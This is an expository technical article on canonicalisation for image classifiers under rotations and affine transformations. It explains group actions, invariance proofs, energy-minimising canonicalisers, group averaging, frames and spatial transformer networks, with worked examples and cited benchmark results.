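# Canonicalisation for image classifiers under rotations and affine transformations, compared with adapting the model

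## Why classifiers fail on rotated images, and the group theory needed

Canonicalisation is a method for making an image classifier insensitive to changes such as rotation. An image classifier is a function, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list. A canonicaliser transforms each image into a standard version, called the canonical form, and the classifier receives only that version. The trained classifier, called the base classifier, keeps its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The main alternative is to change the weights and leave the image as it is.

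Canonicalisation and model adaptation both address the loss of accuracy when a classifier trained on upright images is given transformed ones. Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling*, tested a ResNet18, a small convolutional network, trained on upright handwritten digits from MNIST. It classified 99.35% of upright test digits correctly, but only 55.48% of digits distorted by random affine transformations, which combine rotation, scaling, shear and shifts.

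### How far the problem persists

Larger networks and real photographs narrow the gap but don't close it. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs from ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class collection, each by a random multiple of 45 degrees. They tested three networks on the rotated photographs: a ResNet50; a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another; and CLIP, which was trained to match web images with their captions.

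| Network | Upright (%) | Randomly turned (%) | Turned, then turned back by the known angle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 73.3 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| ViT | 79.4 | 58.8 | 77.4 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 67.0 | 75.3 |

The last column is a control for cropping. Rotating a square picture pushes its corners out of the frame, which might account for some of the lost accuracy. Undoing the rotation exactly leaves only the damage from cropping, which lowers accuracy by about two points. Orientation accounts for the remaining 8 to 22 points. Singhal and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to photographer's bias, the tendency of people to hold their cameras level. Upright scenes therefore dominate the training data, and a sideways dog is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network learned from.

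Small tilts do much less harm. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (Rahman, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on images rotated by random angles from increasingly wide ranges. A ViT's accuracy fell from 81.67% on upright ImageNet photographs to 79.04% for rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, and to 72.66% for rotations of up to 60 degrees. Over the widest range, a ResNet-50 lost about seven points, and DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, lost about four. These results agree with *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf, 2018), which rotated images class by class and found that predictions held steady up to a threshold, which differed between classes, and then broke down.

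Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, also have trouble with rotation. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify which of four orientations a photograph was in. On a 50-image subset, GPT-5 identified every upright photograph and 81% of the upside-down ones, but only 41% of those rotated by 90 degrees and 59% of those rotated by 270. People scored between 97% and 99% on every orientation. When Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model on the task, its accuracy at 90 degrees rose only as its accuracy at 270 fell, and vice versa.

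Newer models do better, but unevenly. In *VRIQ* (2026), three frontier models from 2026 scored 55.1 to 84.8% on figure-rotation puzzles, while seventeen others averaged 25.8%. One of the three, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 35.1% when the puzzles used natural images instead of abstract figures. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if one image was a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.5% of photograph pairs and 92.3% of sketch pairs, but on only 75.6% of pairs of handwritten characters from fifty scripts, many of them rare, where guessing gives 50%.

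These tests measure whether a model can identify the rotation itself, and a model may misjudge the angle of a dog while still recognising it as a dog. Qiu and colleagues got higher accuracy when they asked whether two pictures contained the same object than when they asked whether one was a rotated version of the other. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) is more directly relevant because it counts how often a model changes its answer to a question after a small change to the picture. Rotation was the most disruptive change tried. For several of the changes, a model with 8 billion parameters changed its answers at least as often as one with 2 billion, so size alone does not seem to solve the problem.

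### Groups, actions and orbits

Take a square photograph of a dog, $x$, and four things one can do to it: leave it alone ($e$), or turn it anticlockwise by 90, 180 or 270 degrees ($r$, $r^2$, $r^3$). These four transformations form a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members, here doing one after the other, subject to these conditions:

- Combining two members gives a member: $r$ after $r^3$ is a full turn, which is $e$.
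- The rule is associative, so $(ab)c = a(bc)$.
- One member, the identity $e$, changes nothing.
- Every member has an inverse that undoes it: $r^3$ undoes $r$, and $r^2$ undoes itself.

Canonicalisation depends most on the last condition, that every transformation has an inverse, because it works by undoing the transformation applied to the image. Photographing a dog from its other side is not a transformation in any such group, because no operation on the new photograph can restore what the first one showed.

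A group action is the rule by which each transformation turns one image into another. Write $g \cdot x$ for the result of applying $g$ to $x$. An action must satisfy $e \cdot x = x$ and $g \cdot (h \cdot x) = (gh) \cdot x$, so that two quarter-turns in succession have the same effect as one half-turn. For pictures the rule is

$$(g \cdot x)(p) = x(g^{-1}p),$$

which means that the new image has at point $p$ the colour that the old image had at the point which $g$ carries to $p$. Quarter-turns take a square grid of pixels exactly onto itself, so for them both conditions hold exactly. A turn of 45 degrees lands between pixels and needs interpolation, and then they hold only roughly.

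The orbit of $x$ is the set of all its transformed versions, $G \cdot x = \{g \cdot x : g \in G\}$. The dog's orbit has four members: upright, on one side, upside down, and on the other side. Starting from the upside-down dog gives the same four images. Every image therefore belongs to exactly one orbit, and canonicalisation chooses one member of each orbit to represent the rest.

The stabiliser of $x$ is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged, $G_x = \{g \in G : g \cdot x = x\}$. For the dog, it contains only $e$. A playing card looks the same after a half-turn, so its stabiliser is $\{e, r^2\}$ and its orbit has two members. All four transformations leave a plain disc at the centre of the frame unchanged, so its stabiliser is the whole group and its orbit has one member. For a finite group, the size of the orbit times the size of the stabiliser equals the size of the group,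 which is four here.

Trained networks show traces of this. When Bunne and colleagues rotated pictures of oranges, the network's confidence stayed constant at every angle. For objects with an axis of symmetry, it dropped and then recovered at 180 degrees. The algebra predicts this effect, although a photographed orange is only nearly symmetric. Symmetry also limits canonicalisers, since no method can recover the angle through which a perfect disc has turned, but that angle isn't needed to label the disc.

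### Invariance, equivariance and accuracy

A classifier $f$ is invariant under a group $G$ if $f(g \cdot x) = f(x)$ for every image $x$ and every $g$ in $G$. Such a classifier gives all four dog images the same label, whether or not that label is correct.

Equivariance is the more general property that $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$, where $g$ acts on outputs in a way suited to them. If $f$ marks which pixels belong to a dog, turning the photograph should turn the marked region too. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests this by applying a quarter-turn to each image, extracting DINOv2's features, turning the features back, and marking out the objects from them. An exactly equivariant network would score the same with or without the turn. DINOv2's score, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 0.762 without the turn to 0.456 with it.

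Invariance is the special case in which $g$ leaves the output unchanged. It suits class labels but not RotBench, where the right answer changes with every quarter-turn. An invariant function gives the same answer for all four rotations of an image, so it is right for only one of them.

An invariant classifier can still be inaccurate. One that labels every image "dog" is invariant under every group, but it is wrong about every image of anything else. Rahman and colleagues put a trained canonicaliser in front of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved when they rotated an image by up to 30 degrees. The canonicaliser cut that movement by more than half, but it also reduced accuracy from 96.32% to 91.11% on upright images and from 91.15% to 90.66% on rotated ones. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026),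 on training multimodal models to answer alike across altered views of a picture, also warns that a stable prediction may be wrong in high-stakes uses such as medical images.

The group's transformations must also preserve the labels. A half-turn changes a 6 into a 9. If a 6 and a 9 lie in one orbit, an invariant classifier must give them the same label and get one wrong, so it cannot exceed 50% accuracy on a test made up of such pairs. Similarly, a reflection changes a b into a d. Whole words can change too. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) uses images of text that reads as a different string after a half-turn.

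Moderate rotations, such as those of up to 60 degrees either way, do not form a group, because two turns of 60 degrees make one of 120. Three make a half-turn, which turns a 6 into a 9. A classifier that is exactly invariant to each permitted rotation therefore cannot distinguish the two digits, even though no single permitted rotation turns one into the other.

### Affine transformations as matrices

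Quarter-turns are a finite group. Most of the groups of practical interest are continuous, and matrices give a compact way to write them. An affine transformation sends a point $(u, v)$ of the plane to a new point by a linear map followed by a shift. Appending a 1 to the coordinates turns the whole operation into a single multiplication:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a & b & s \\ c & d & t \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad ad - bc \neq 0.$$

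The four numbers $a, b, c, d$ determine the rotation, scaling, shear and reflection, and $s$ and $t$ determine the shift. The condition on the right guarantees that the transformation has an inverse. Applying one transformation after another corresponds to multiplying their matrices, so the group operation is matrix multiplication.

For the dog, let the photograph have side $n$ and put the origin at its lower left corner. A quarter-turn about the centre of the picture sends $(u, v)$ to $(n - v, u)$, and its matrix is

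$$r = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & n \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its fourth power is the identity matrix. The $n$ in the corner appears because rotating about the centre is the same as rotating about the origin and then shifting.

The dimension of a continuous group is the number of independent numbers needed to pick out one member.

| Group | Usual symbol | Free numbers | Dimension |
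|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations about a fixed point | SO(2) | the angle | 1 |
| Rotations with translations | SE(2) | the angle and two shifts | 3 |
| Invertible linear maps | GL(2, ℝ) | $a, b, c, d$ | 4 |
| Affine maps | Aff(2, ℝ) | $a, b, c, d, s, t$ | 6 |
| Homographies | PGL(3, ℝ) | nine matrix entries, less one for overall scale | 8 |

Homographies are the perspective changes that appear when a camera views a flat surface at an angle. They let the bottom row of the 3×3 matrix vary and divide the result by its third coordinate, so multiplying all nine entries by the same nonzero number doesn't change the transformation.

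The higher a group's dimension, the harder it is to search. Trying ten values for each parameter gives ten candidates for rotations, a million for affine maps and a hundred million for homographies. But a classifier's accuracy depends more on the size of the distortions in the test set than on the dimension of the group. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, the ResNet18 scored 55.48% on digits under affine maps and 87.95% on digits under homographies, even though the homographies include every affine map.

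### Routes to invariance

Data augmentation is the most common remedy. During training, the programmer adds transformed copies of each image with the same label, so the network learns to recognise a dog at different angles without any change to its architecture. Rahman and colleagues point out that this encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it in the trained model. In figures that Singhal and colleagues take from earlier work, a ResNet50 trained with rotated copies scored 94.9% on upright CIFAR-10 images and 90.1% on randomly rotated ones. The programmer also has to choose the transformations before training, and changing them means retraining the network.

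Equivariant architectures build the symmetry into the network. For quarter-turns, a layer applies each of its filters in all four orientations and keeps the four resulting maps. A quarter-turn of the dog then turns each map and moves it to the next of the four places. If every later layer preserves this arrangement, and the last step averages over all places and positions, the result is the same for all four orientations of the dog. This holds for any weights, even before training. But Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* that someone must design the network for the particular group and train it from scratch.

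Kim and colleagues add that such networks can be hard to scale, though that objection has weakened for small groups. *REViT* (2026) describes a transformer that is equivariant to quarter-turns and reflections. It scores 79.27% on ImageNet, compared with 72.08% for a somewhat larger ordinary ViT trained with rotated and flipped copies of the images. REViT also contains convolutions, which the ordinary ViT lacks, so equivariance may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

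Averaging over transformations runs the unchanged trained network on every image in the orbit (here, all four images of the dog) and averages the predictions.

If the input is canonicalised, the base classifier needs to handle only one of the four dogs. The canonicaliser picks the same member of the orbit for all four, ideally the upright one, and the classifier labels that. A similar correction helped two text recognition programs in *Seeing Straight* (2025), where turning scanned pages upright before reading them nearly doubled Tesseract's accuracy and raised docTR's almost fourfold.

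Adaptation instead changes the model's weights to suit rotated images. An engineer can do this before deployment, using labelled examples of the new orientations, or let the model update its weights on unlabelled inputs as they arrive, which is called test-time adaptation.

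## What canonicalisation guarantees and what the guarantee assumes

Canonicalisation makes any classifier invariant if the canonicaliser maps every member of an orbit to the same canonical form, whether or not that form is upright.

### Definition and proof

A canonicalisation is a function $h$ from images to images that satisfies two conditions for every image $x$ and every transformation $g$ in the group $G$:

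$$h(g \cdot x) = h(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h(x) \in G \cdot x.$$

The left-hand condition means that every member of an orbit maps to the same image, and the right-hand condition means that this image belongs to the orbit. *Equivariance via Minimal Frame Averaging for More Symmetries and Efficiency* (Lin, Helwig and colleagues, 2024) calls them uniqueness and representativeness. For example, if the transformations are all reorderings of a list of numbers, sorting meets both conditions, because every reordering sorts to the same list and that list is itself one of the reorderings.

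Now let $f$ be any classifier, and put $h$ in front of it. For every $g$,

$$f(h(g \cdot x)) = f(h(x)),$$

because $h(g \cdot x)$ and $h(x)$ are the same image. The combination is therefore invariant, whatever $f$ does with images it receives directly.

This proof needs only uniqueness. A function that replaced every image with a blank square would satisfy uniqueness, and the classifier would then give every image the same label. Representativeness rules this out because orbits don't overlap, so images from different orbits have different canonical forms. The only information lost is each image's position within its orbit. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that every invariant function of the image can be computed from a canonicaliser's output if and only if that output determines a canonical form within the orbit.

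### Predicting the transformation

Most canonicalisers don't produce $h(x)$ directly. They find a transformation $c(x)$, an estimate of how the picture has moved away from its canonical form, and then undo it, so that $h(x) = c(x)^{-1} \cdot x$. This form comes from Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*. It works if $c$ is equivariant:

$$c(g \cdot x) = g\,c(x).$$

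If $c$ returns $r$ for a certain picture of the dog, for instance, it must return $r^2$ after another quarter-turn. Then

$$c(g \cdot x)^{-1} \cdot (g \cdot x) = \big(g\,c(x)\big)^{-1} g \cdot x = c(x)^{-1} g^{-1} g \cdot x = c(x)^{-1} \cdot x,$$

so $f(c(x)^{-1} \cdot x)$ is invariant. Representativeness comes free, since $c(x)^{-1}$ is a member of the group. When the output should turn with the input, as with a mask marking the dog's pixels, the program applies $c(x)$ to the output at the end.

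*Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (Puny, Atzmon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that needs no neural network. The transformations add a constant to every number in a list $x$, as a change of brightness does to pixel values (ignoring pixels that are already fully white or black). Let $c(x)$ be the average of the numbers. Adding 10 to every pixel raises the average by 10, so $c$ is equivariant, and subtracting the average gives the same picture at every brightness.

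The function $c$ must still be equivariant, but Kaba and colleagues argue that it can be simple because it only has to find the orientation, while $f$ does the recognising and needs no constraint. A later section covers the small networks they trained to find the orientation.

Their theory also allows $c$ to be less exact when $f$ is already invariant to some of the transformations. If $f$ is invariant under a subgroup $K$, then $c$ only needs to satisfy $c(g \cdot x) = g\,c(x)\,k$ for some $k$ in $K$. The classifier may then receive $k^{-1} c(x)^{-1} \cdot x$ instead of $c(x)^{-1} \cdot x$, but it gives both the same label. For example, if $f$ is invariant to translations, a canonicaliser for rotations and translations needs to find only the angle.

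### Minimising an energy

A search can take the place of a predictor. Choose an energy $E$, which is a function that gives each image a number. For an input $x$, try undoing each transformation in turn, and keep the one that leaves the lowest energy:

$$c(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; E(g^{-1} \cdot x).$$

To see that this $c$ is equivariant, transform the input by some $k$ and look at the energy of the candidate $kg$:

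$$E\big((kg)^{-1} \cdot (k \cdot x)\big) = E(g^{-1} k^{-1} k \cdot x) = E(g^{-1} \cdot x).$$

The candidate $kg$ has the same energy for $k \cdot x$ as $g$ has for $x$. As $g$ runs through the whole group, so does $kg$. So if $g^*$ is selected for $x$, then $kg^*$ is selected for $k \cdot x$, which is the condition $c(k \cdot x) = k\,c(x)$.

Neither $E$ nor $f$ has to be equivariant or invariant, because the symmetry comes from searching the whole orbit. Every image in an orbit generates the same set of candidates, so the search finds the same lowest-energy candidate whichever image it starts from.

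Take the dog again, with $x$ the upright picture. Suppose that $x$ has energy 1.2, the upside-down picture $r^2 \cdot x$ has energy 2.0, and the sideways pictures $r \cdot x$ and $r^3 \cdot x$ have energies 2.7 and 3.1. Undoing $e$, $r$, $r^2$ and $r^3$ on $x$ then gives energies of 1.2, 3.1, 2.0 and 2.7. The table shows the search for each of the four possible inputs.

| Input | Undo $e$ | Undo $r$ | Undo $r^2$ | Undo $r^3$ | $c$ | Canonical form |
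|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | **1.2** | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | $e$ | $x$ |
| $r \cdot x$ | 2.7 | **1.2** | 3.1 | 2.0 | $r$ | $x$ |
| $r^2 \cdot x$ | 2.0 | 2.7 | **1.2** | 3.1 | $r^2$ | $x$ |
| $r^3 \cdot x$ | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | **1.2** | $r^3$ | $x$ |

Each quarter-turn of the input shifts the list of energies by one place. The selected transformation changes to compensate for the turn, so the selected image stays the same.

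Invariance doesn't depend on what the energy $E$ measures. If $E$ were the brightness of the top left pixel, the search would rotate every image until its darkest corner was at the top left. Barring ties, the result would be exactly invariant, but most of the canonical forms would be sideways or upside down.

### When the premises fail

The argument assumes that the transformations form a group, but practical searches often cover only part of one. Lindner and colleagues, for example, searched over scale factors between 1/1.8 and 1.8. These don't form a group, since enlarging twice by 1.8 gives a factor of 3.24, which is outside the range. Suppose a picture's energy is lowest at 0.8 times its original size. A search from the original will find that version, but a search from a copy enlarged by 1.8 can shrink it only to the original size, so the two inputs get different canonical forms. Allowing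 every scale would restore the group, but an energy may have no minimum on an unbounded group. This is one of the difficulties with the full affine group.

The transformations must also act exactly and have exact inverses, because the proof cancels $k^{-1}k$. Quarter-turns meet these conditions, but a 45-degree turn blurs the pixels and cuts off the corners, so searches that start from two members of an orbit compare slightly different sets of images. A change of camera position has no inverse, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover this case. They use generative models to produce the other views, and report approximate invariance for some of the easier ones.

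The guarantee also assumes that the search finds the candidate with the lowest energy. A program can try all four candidates in the dog example, but with a continuous group it has to use a method that may stop too early. The dog example can show the effect of stopping early. A search might move by one quarter-turn at a time and stop when neither neighbour has lower energy. From either sideways picture, it moves to the upright one. From the upside-down picture, which has energy 2.0, both neighbours have higher energy (2.7 and 3.1), so it stays where it is. The classifier then receives an upside-down dog for one of the four inputs and an upright dog for the other three.

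Kaba and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice when they canonicalised randomly rotated handwritten digits using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the angle in the direction that lowers the energy. They found that it could get stuck where the energy was nearly flat. The error rate was 3.35%, compared with 4.90% for the same kind of classifier without a canonicaliser and 2.41% when a small network chose among the four quarter-turns instead.

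### Ties and symmetric images

Two minima can also be equally low. Suppose the upside-down dog had energy 1.2 too, and the program breaks ties by taking the first transformation in the order $e$, $r$, $r^2$, $r^3$. It then returns the upright dog for the inputs $x$ and $r \cdot x$, but the upside-down dog for $r^2 \cdot x$ and $r^3 \cdot x$. The outputs differ even though each search is exact, because the tie-breaking rule ranks transformations, and the transformation that leads to a given picture depends on the input.

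A tie-breaking rule based on the images themselves avoids this. The program could compare the tied images pixel by pixel in reading order and choose the one that is darker at the first difference. All four inputs produce the same pair of tied images, so the rule chooses the same image each time. Kaba and colleagues conjecture that exact ties of this kind almost never arise when a neural network computes the energy. Their conjecture does not cover near-ties, where a little noise can change which image is chosen. The section on continuity returns to these.

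Symmetric images always produce ties, but these are harmless because the classifier receives the same image whichever option the program picks. For the playing card, undoing $e$ and undoing $r^2$ give the same picture and therefore the same energy.

The algebra needs a small repair, however, because no function $c$ can be strictly equivariant on such an image. For the card, $r^2 \cdot x = x$, so equivariance would require

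$$c(x) = c(r^2 \cdot x) = r^2 c(x),$$

and cancelling $c(x)$ gives $r^2 = e$, which is false. The same contradiction arises for every image whose stabiliser contains more than the identity. Kaba and colleagues therefore weaken the condition to one they call relaxed equivariance. For each $g$ and $x$ there must be some $s$ in the stabiliser $G_x$ such that

$$c(g \cdot x) = g\,s\,c(x).$$

For the dog, $s$ can only be $e$, and the condition is the original one. For a sideways card, $c$ may return either $r$ or $r^3$. The invariance proof survives with one more step, which Lindner and colleagues write out:

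$$c(g \cdot x)^{-1} \cdot (g \cdot x) = c(x)^{-1} s^{-1} g^{-1} g \cdot x = c(x)^{-1} s^{-1} \cdot x = c(x)^{-1} \cdot x.$$

The last equality holds because $s^{-1}$ leaves $x$ unchanged. Kaba and colleagues then prove that minimising an energy gives a relaxed equivariant $c$ whenever the minimising transformations for an image differ only by members of its stabiliser. This condition is the precise version of the requirement that each orbit have a single lowest-energy image.

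For class labels, relaxed invariance is the same as ordinary invariance. For outputs that turn with the input, the relaxed condition is weaker than strict equivariance. Kaba and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a strictly equivariant function must give a symmetric output for a symmetric input. For example, it could not turn a uniformly grey square into an asymmetric picture.

### What Kaba and colleagues prove about universality

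Kaba and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a canonicaliser doesn't limit which continuous invariant functions a classifier can approximate. A family of functions is universal if, for every continuous target function of the relevant kind, every compact (here, closed and bounded) set of inputs and every tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, some choice of weights brings the model within $\epsilon$ of the target on the whole set. If the canonicaliser $c$ is continuous and equivariant, and the prediction network $f$ comes from a universal family such as multilayer perceptrons, then the combined model is universal for equivariant functions, which include invariant ones.

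For an invariant target $\psi$ the proof is short. Because $\psi$ takes the same value all over an orbit, $\psi(x) = \psi(h(x))$. Choose weights that bring $f$ within $\epsilon$ of $\psi$ on the canonical forms. Then

$$|\psi(x) - f(h(x))| = |\psi(h(x)) - f(h(x))| \le \epsilon.$$

Continuity is needed only so that a compact set of inputs has a compact set of canonical forms, as the definition of universality requires.

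That condition matters because a minimum can jump from one candidate to another when the image changes slightly. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes that the energy-minimising version isn't guaranteed to be continuous, and Kaba and colleagues list as a limitation that their method isn't guaranteed to be smooth. So their universality theorem doesn't cover energy minimisation in general. For rotations and invariant targets, continuity isn't needed. All the rotated copies of a compact set of images together form a compact set, so $f$ can be chosen to approximate $\psi$ on all of them, and the displayed line then holds even if $h$ jumps. Ma and colleagues state a universality theorem for canonicalisation that doesn't require the canonicaliser to be continuous.

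The universality theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, which has little bearing on a pretrained base classifier. If the weights are fixed, $f \circ h$ is one particular function, and it may perform poorly.

### Averaging over the orbit

The idea of moving an input to a standard form is much older than deep learning, and so is its main alternative. According to *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch proposed two ways in 1947 for a network of nerve cells to recognise a shape at any size or position, or a chord in any key. One used feedback to bring the input to a standard form, and the other combined the responses to many transformed versions of it.

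The modern form of the second mechanism is group averaging. Let $f$ return a probability for each class instead of a single label. The averaged classifier is

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} f(g^{-1} \cdot x).$$

Transforming $x$ only reorders the terms of the sum, so $\bar f$ is invariant for any $f$. For all rotations, an integral over the angle replaces the sum. Computing $\bar f$ requires no minimisation or tie-breaking, but the classifier has to run on every member of the orbit.

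Averaging also has a guarantee about error, which canonicalisation lacks. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (Zhou, Foit and colleagues, 2026) sets out this guarantee for squared error, assuming that the right answer is invariant and that every member of an orbit is equally likely to appear as an input. Under these assumptions, averaging reduces the expected error by exactly the mean squared difference between $f$ and $\bar f$, so it cannot increase that expected error.

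Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the upright picture of the dog, 0.3 for each sideways one and 0.2 for the upside-down one. The correct probability is 1.

| | Probability of "dog" | Squared error, upright input | Mean squared error, all four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Group average | 0.425 for every input | 0.33 | 0.33 |
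| Canonical form upright | 0.9 for every input | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Canonical form upside down | 0.2 for every input | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Averaging helps when all four orientations are equally common. If nearly all the inputs are upright, as with ordinary photographs, this assumption fails and averaging does harm. For example, when Zhou and colleagues used averaging with networks that predict fluid motion, it improved many predictions but not those for a shear flow, whose starting conditions broke the symmetry of the underlying equations. Canonicalisation can do much better or much worse than averaging, depending on which image the energy selects.

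For classifiers trained with the canonicaliser or the averaging already in place, *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) compares bounds on the generalisation error, the gap between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on new data. The bounds depend on the covering number, which is how many small balls it takes to cover the set of inputs the model has to handle. The bounds for canonicalised models are at best equal to those for averaged models and at worst equal to those for models with no symmetry. For a finite group, the covering numbers at these two extremes differ by at most a factor of $|G|$, so the difference is small for quarter-turns, where $|G| = 4$.

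In their experiment on rotated handwritten digits, with quarter-turns as the group, accuracy followed the predicted order: 94.7% for a plain convolutional network, 95.5% with a canonicaliser whose weights were random and fixed, 96.5% with a trained canonicaliser, and 97.3% with group averaging. Sverdlov and colleagues warn that their bounds may not be tight. They also cite an earlier proof by Behrooz Tahmasebi and Stefanie Jegelka that, in some settings, canonicalised models can approximate the target more closely than averaged ones, and so can have lower expected error given enough data. The digits experiment is weak evidence about a fixed classifier trained only on upright images, because the networks in the experiment could learn to handle whatever orientations the averaging presented to them.

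### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation averages the predictions over several transformed copies of a picture, usually a small selection. Lindner and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee invariance. Suppose the program averages over the picture it receives and the same picture turned by 90 degrees. If it receives the upright dog, it averages over the upright picture and a sideways one, but if it receives that sideways picture, it averages over the sideways picture and an upside-down one. With the probabilities in the table, the average is 0.6 for the upright dog and 0.25 for the sideways dog.

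If the selected transformations form a group, the average is exactly invariant to that group, provided the transformations are applied exactly. In one of their comparisons, Lindner and colleagues used sixteen equally spaced rotations, which form a group. In principle, turning the image by 22.5 degrees therefore only reorders the sixteen copies, while turning it by 10 degrees produces sixteen new ones. With randomly chosen angles, the average loses even this exact invariance. Zhou and colleagues point out that such averages depend on the distribution the transformations are drawn from.

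### Frames

Puny and colleagues found a way to average over fewer images and keep exact invariance. A frame is a rule that assigns to each input $x$ a non-empty set of transformations $\mathcal{F}(x)$, a subset of the group. It has to be equivariant as a set, which means that $\mathcal{F}(k \cdot x) = k\,\mathcal{F}(x)$. The averaged classifier is then

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}(x)|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{F}(x)} f(g^{-1} \cdot x).$$

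When the input changes to $k \cdot x$, each $g$ in the frame becomes $kg$, and $(kg)^{-1} k \cdot x = g^{-1} \cdot x$. The classifier therefore runs on the same images as before. Test-time augmentation with a fixed selection of angles lacks this guarantee because the selection doesn't change with the input.

Group averaging uses the whole group as the frame, while an equivariant $c(x)$ is a frame with one member. Frames of intermediate size can also be useful. Suppose the input is a set of points in the plane, such as the outline of a fish. Principal component analysis, a standard calculation, finds the direction in which the points spread out most. Rotating the points to make that direction horizontal fixes the angle except for a half-turn, since the calculation doesn't determine which end is the head. Averaging the classifier's outputs over the two remaining rotations gives exact invariance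 with two runs. The method fails when no single direction has the greatest spread, as with the corners of a square. *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (2026) generalises frames further by letting the transformations have different weights, which can vary with the input.

Frames waste computation on symmetric inputs. Puny and colleagues prove that a frame must have at least as many members as the input's stabiliser. For a playing card that looks the same after a half-turn, the frame has at least two transformations, and both produce the same picture, so the classifier processes it twice.

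Ma and colleagues remove the waste by averaging over images instead of transformations. They widen the definition of canonicalisation so that $\mathcal{C}(x)$ can be a set of images from the orbit, the same set for every member. Their theorem is that the two approaches are equivalent. For every frame there is an orbit canonicalisation that gives the same average for every $f$ and every $x$, and for every orbit canonicalisation there is such a frame. The sizes are related by

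$$|\mathcal{F}(x)| = |G_x| \cdot |\mathcal{C}(x)|.$$

The card needs a frame with two members but only one canonical image, and the difference can be much larger. Ma and colleagues describe a graph of nine coloured nodes, five of one colour and two of each of two others, with a frame containing every reordering that sorts the nodes by colour. The frame has $5! \times 2! \times 2! = 480$ members, which all produce the same graph.

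Lin and colleagues show how to build the smallest frames from a canonical form $x_0$. The frame for $x$ consists of all the transformations that carry $x_0$ to $x$, and no smaller frame is contained in it. Designing a good frame therefore reduces to finding a good canonical form, which they warn can be hard for some groups.

The equivalence also gives another way to handle a tie. If the upright and upside-down dog pictures have equal energy, the program can classify both and average the predictions. The result is exactly invariant, but the classifier has to run twice.

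### What accuracy requires

All of this concerns whether the answers agree, and they can agree on the wrong label. In the table of probabilities, an energy that favours the upside-down dog gives "dog" a probability of 0.2 for all four inputs. The classifier alone would at least have recognised the upright one. Singhal and colleagues make the same point: the canonical form may be out-of-distribution for the classifier that receives it. They list three further assumptions for high accuracy:

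- At least one image in the orbit is in-distribution.
- The energy is lower for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution ones.
- The classifier performs best on in-distribution images.

If an image meets the first two assumptions, minimising the energy returns an in-distribution version of it. If the third also holds, the classifier is more likely to label that version correctly, though this isn't guaranteed. The canonical form can have any orientation that the classifier classifies well, and needn't be upright.

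Each assumption can fail separately. The first fails if someone photographs the dog at a tilt of 45 degrees and the group contains only quarter-turns. Every member of the orbit is then tilted, so no choice of energy can yield an upright one. The darkest-corner energy violates the second assumption, because a corner's darkness has little to do with which way up the dog is. Lindner and colleagues caution that a more sensible energy can fail too, since an image may look typical without being in the right pose. Kaba and colleagues add that some images, including certain astronomical and biological ones, may contain nothing that identifies a meaningful standard orientation. The third assumption fails if the classifier confuses two breeds of dog even in ordinary photographs.

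The method can misclassify handwritten digits even when all three assumptions hold, because a half-turn can change a digit's label. If a 9 has lower energy upside down than upright, the canonicaliser rotates it by 180 degrees, and the classifier correctly labels the rotated image a 6.

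## Networks trained to predict the correcting transformation

One way to get canonical forms that a classifier handles well is to train a second network, the canonicaliser, to find them. All the methods in this section do this, but they treat the base classifier differently. It may be trained from scratch alongside the canonicaliser, fine-tuned from pretrained weights, or kept frozen.

### Spatial transformers

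In an early version of the idea, Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, put a module in front of a classifier that warps each image before passing it on. The module has three parts:

1. A small localisation network takes the image $x$ and outputs the six numbers of an affine matrix $A$.
2. A grid generator computes, for each pixel position $p$ of the output, the point $Ap$ in the input from which to take the colour.
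3. A sampler reads the colour at that point, interpolating between neighbouring pixels.

The output has colour $x(Ap)$ at $p$, so it is the image $A^{-1} \cdot x$, and $A$ corresponds to $c(x)$ in the previous section.

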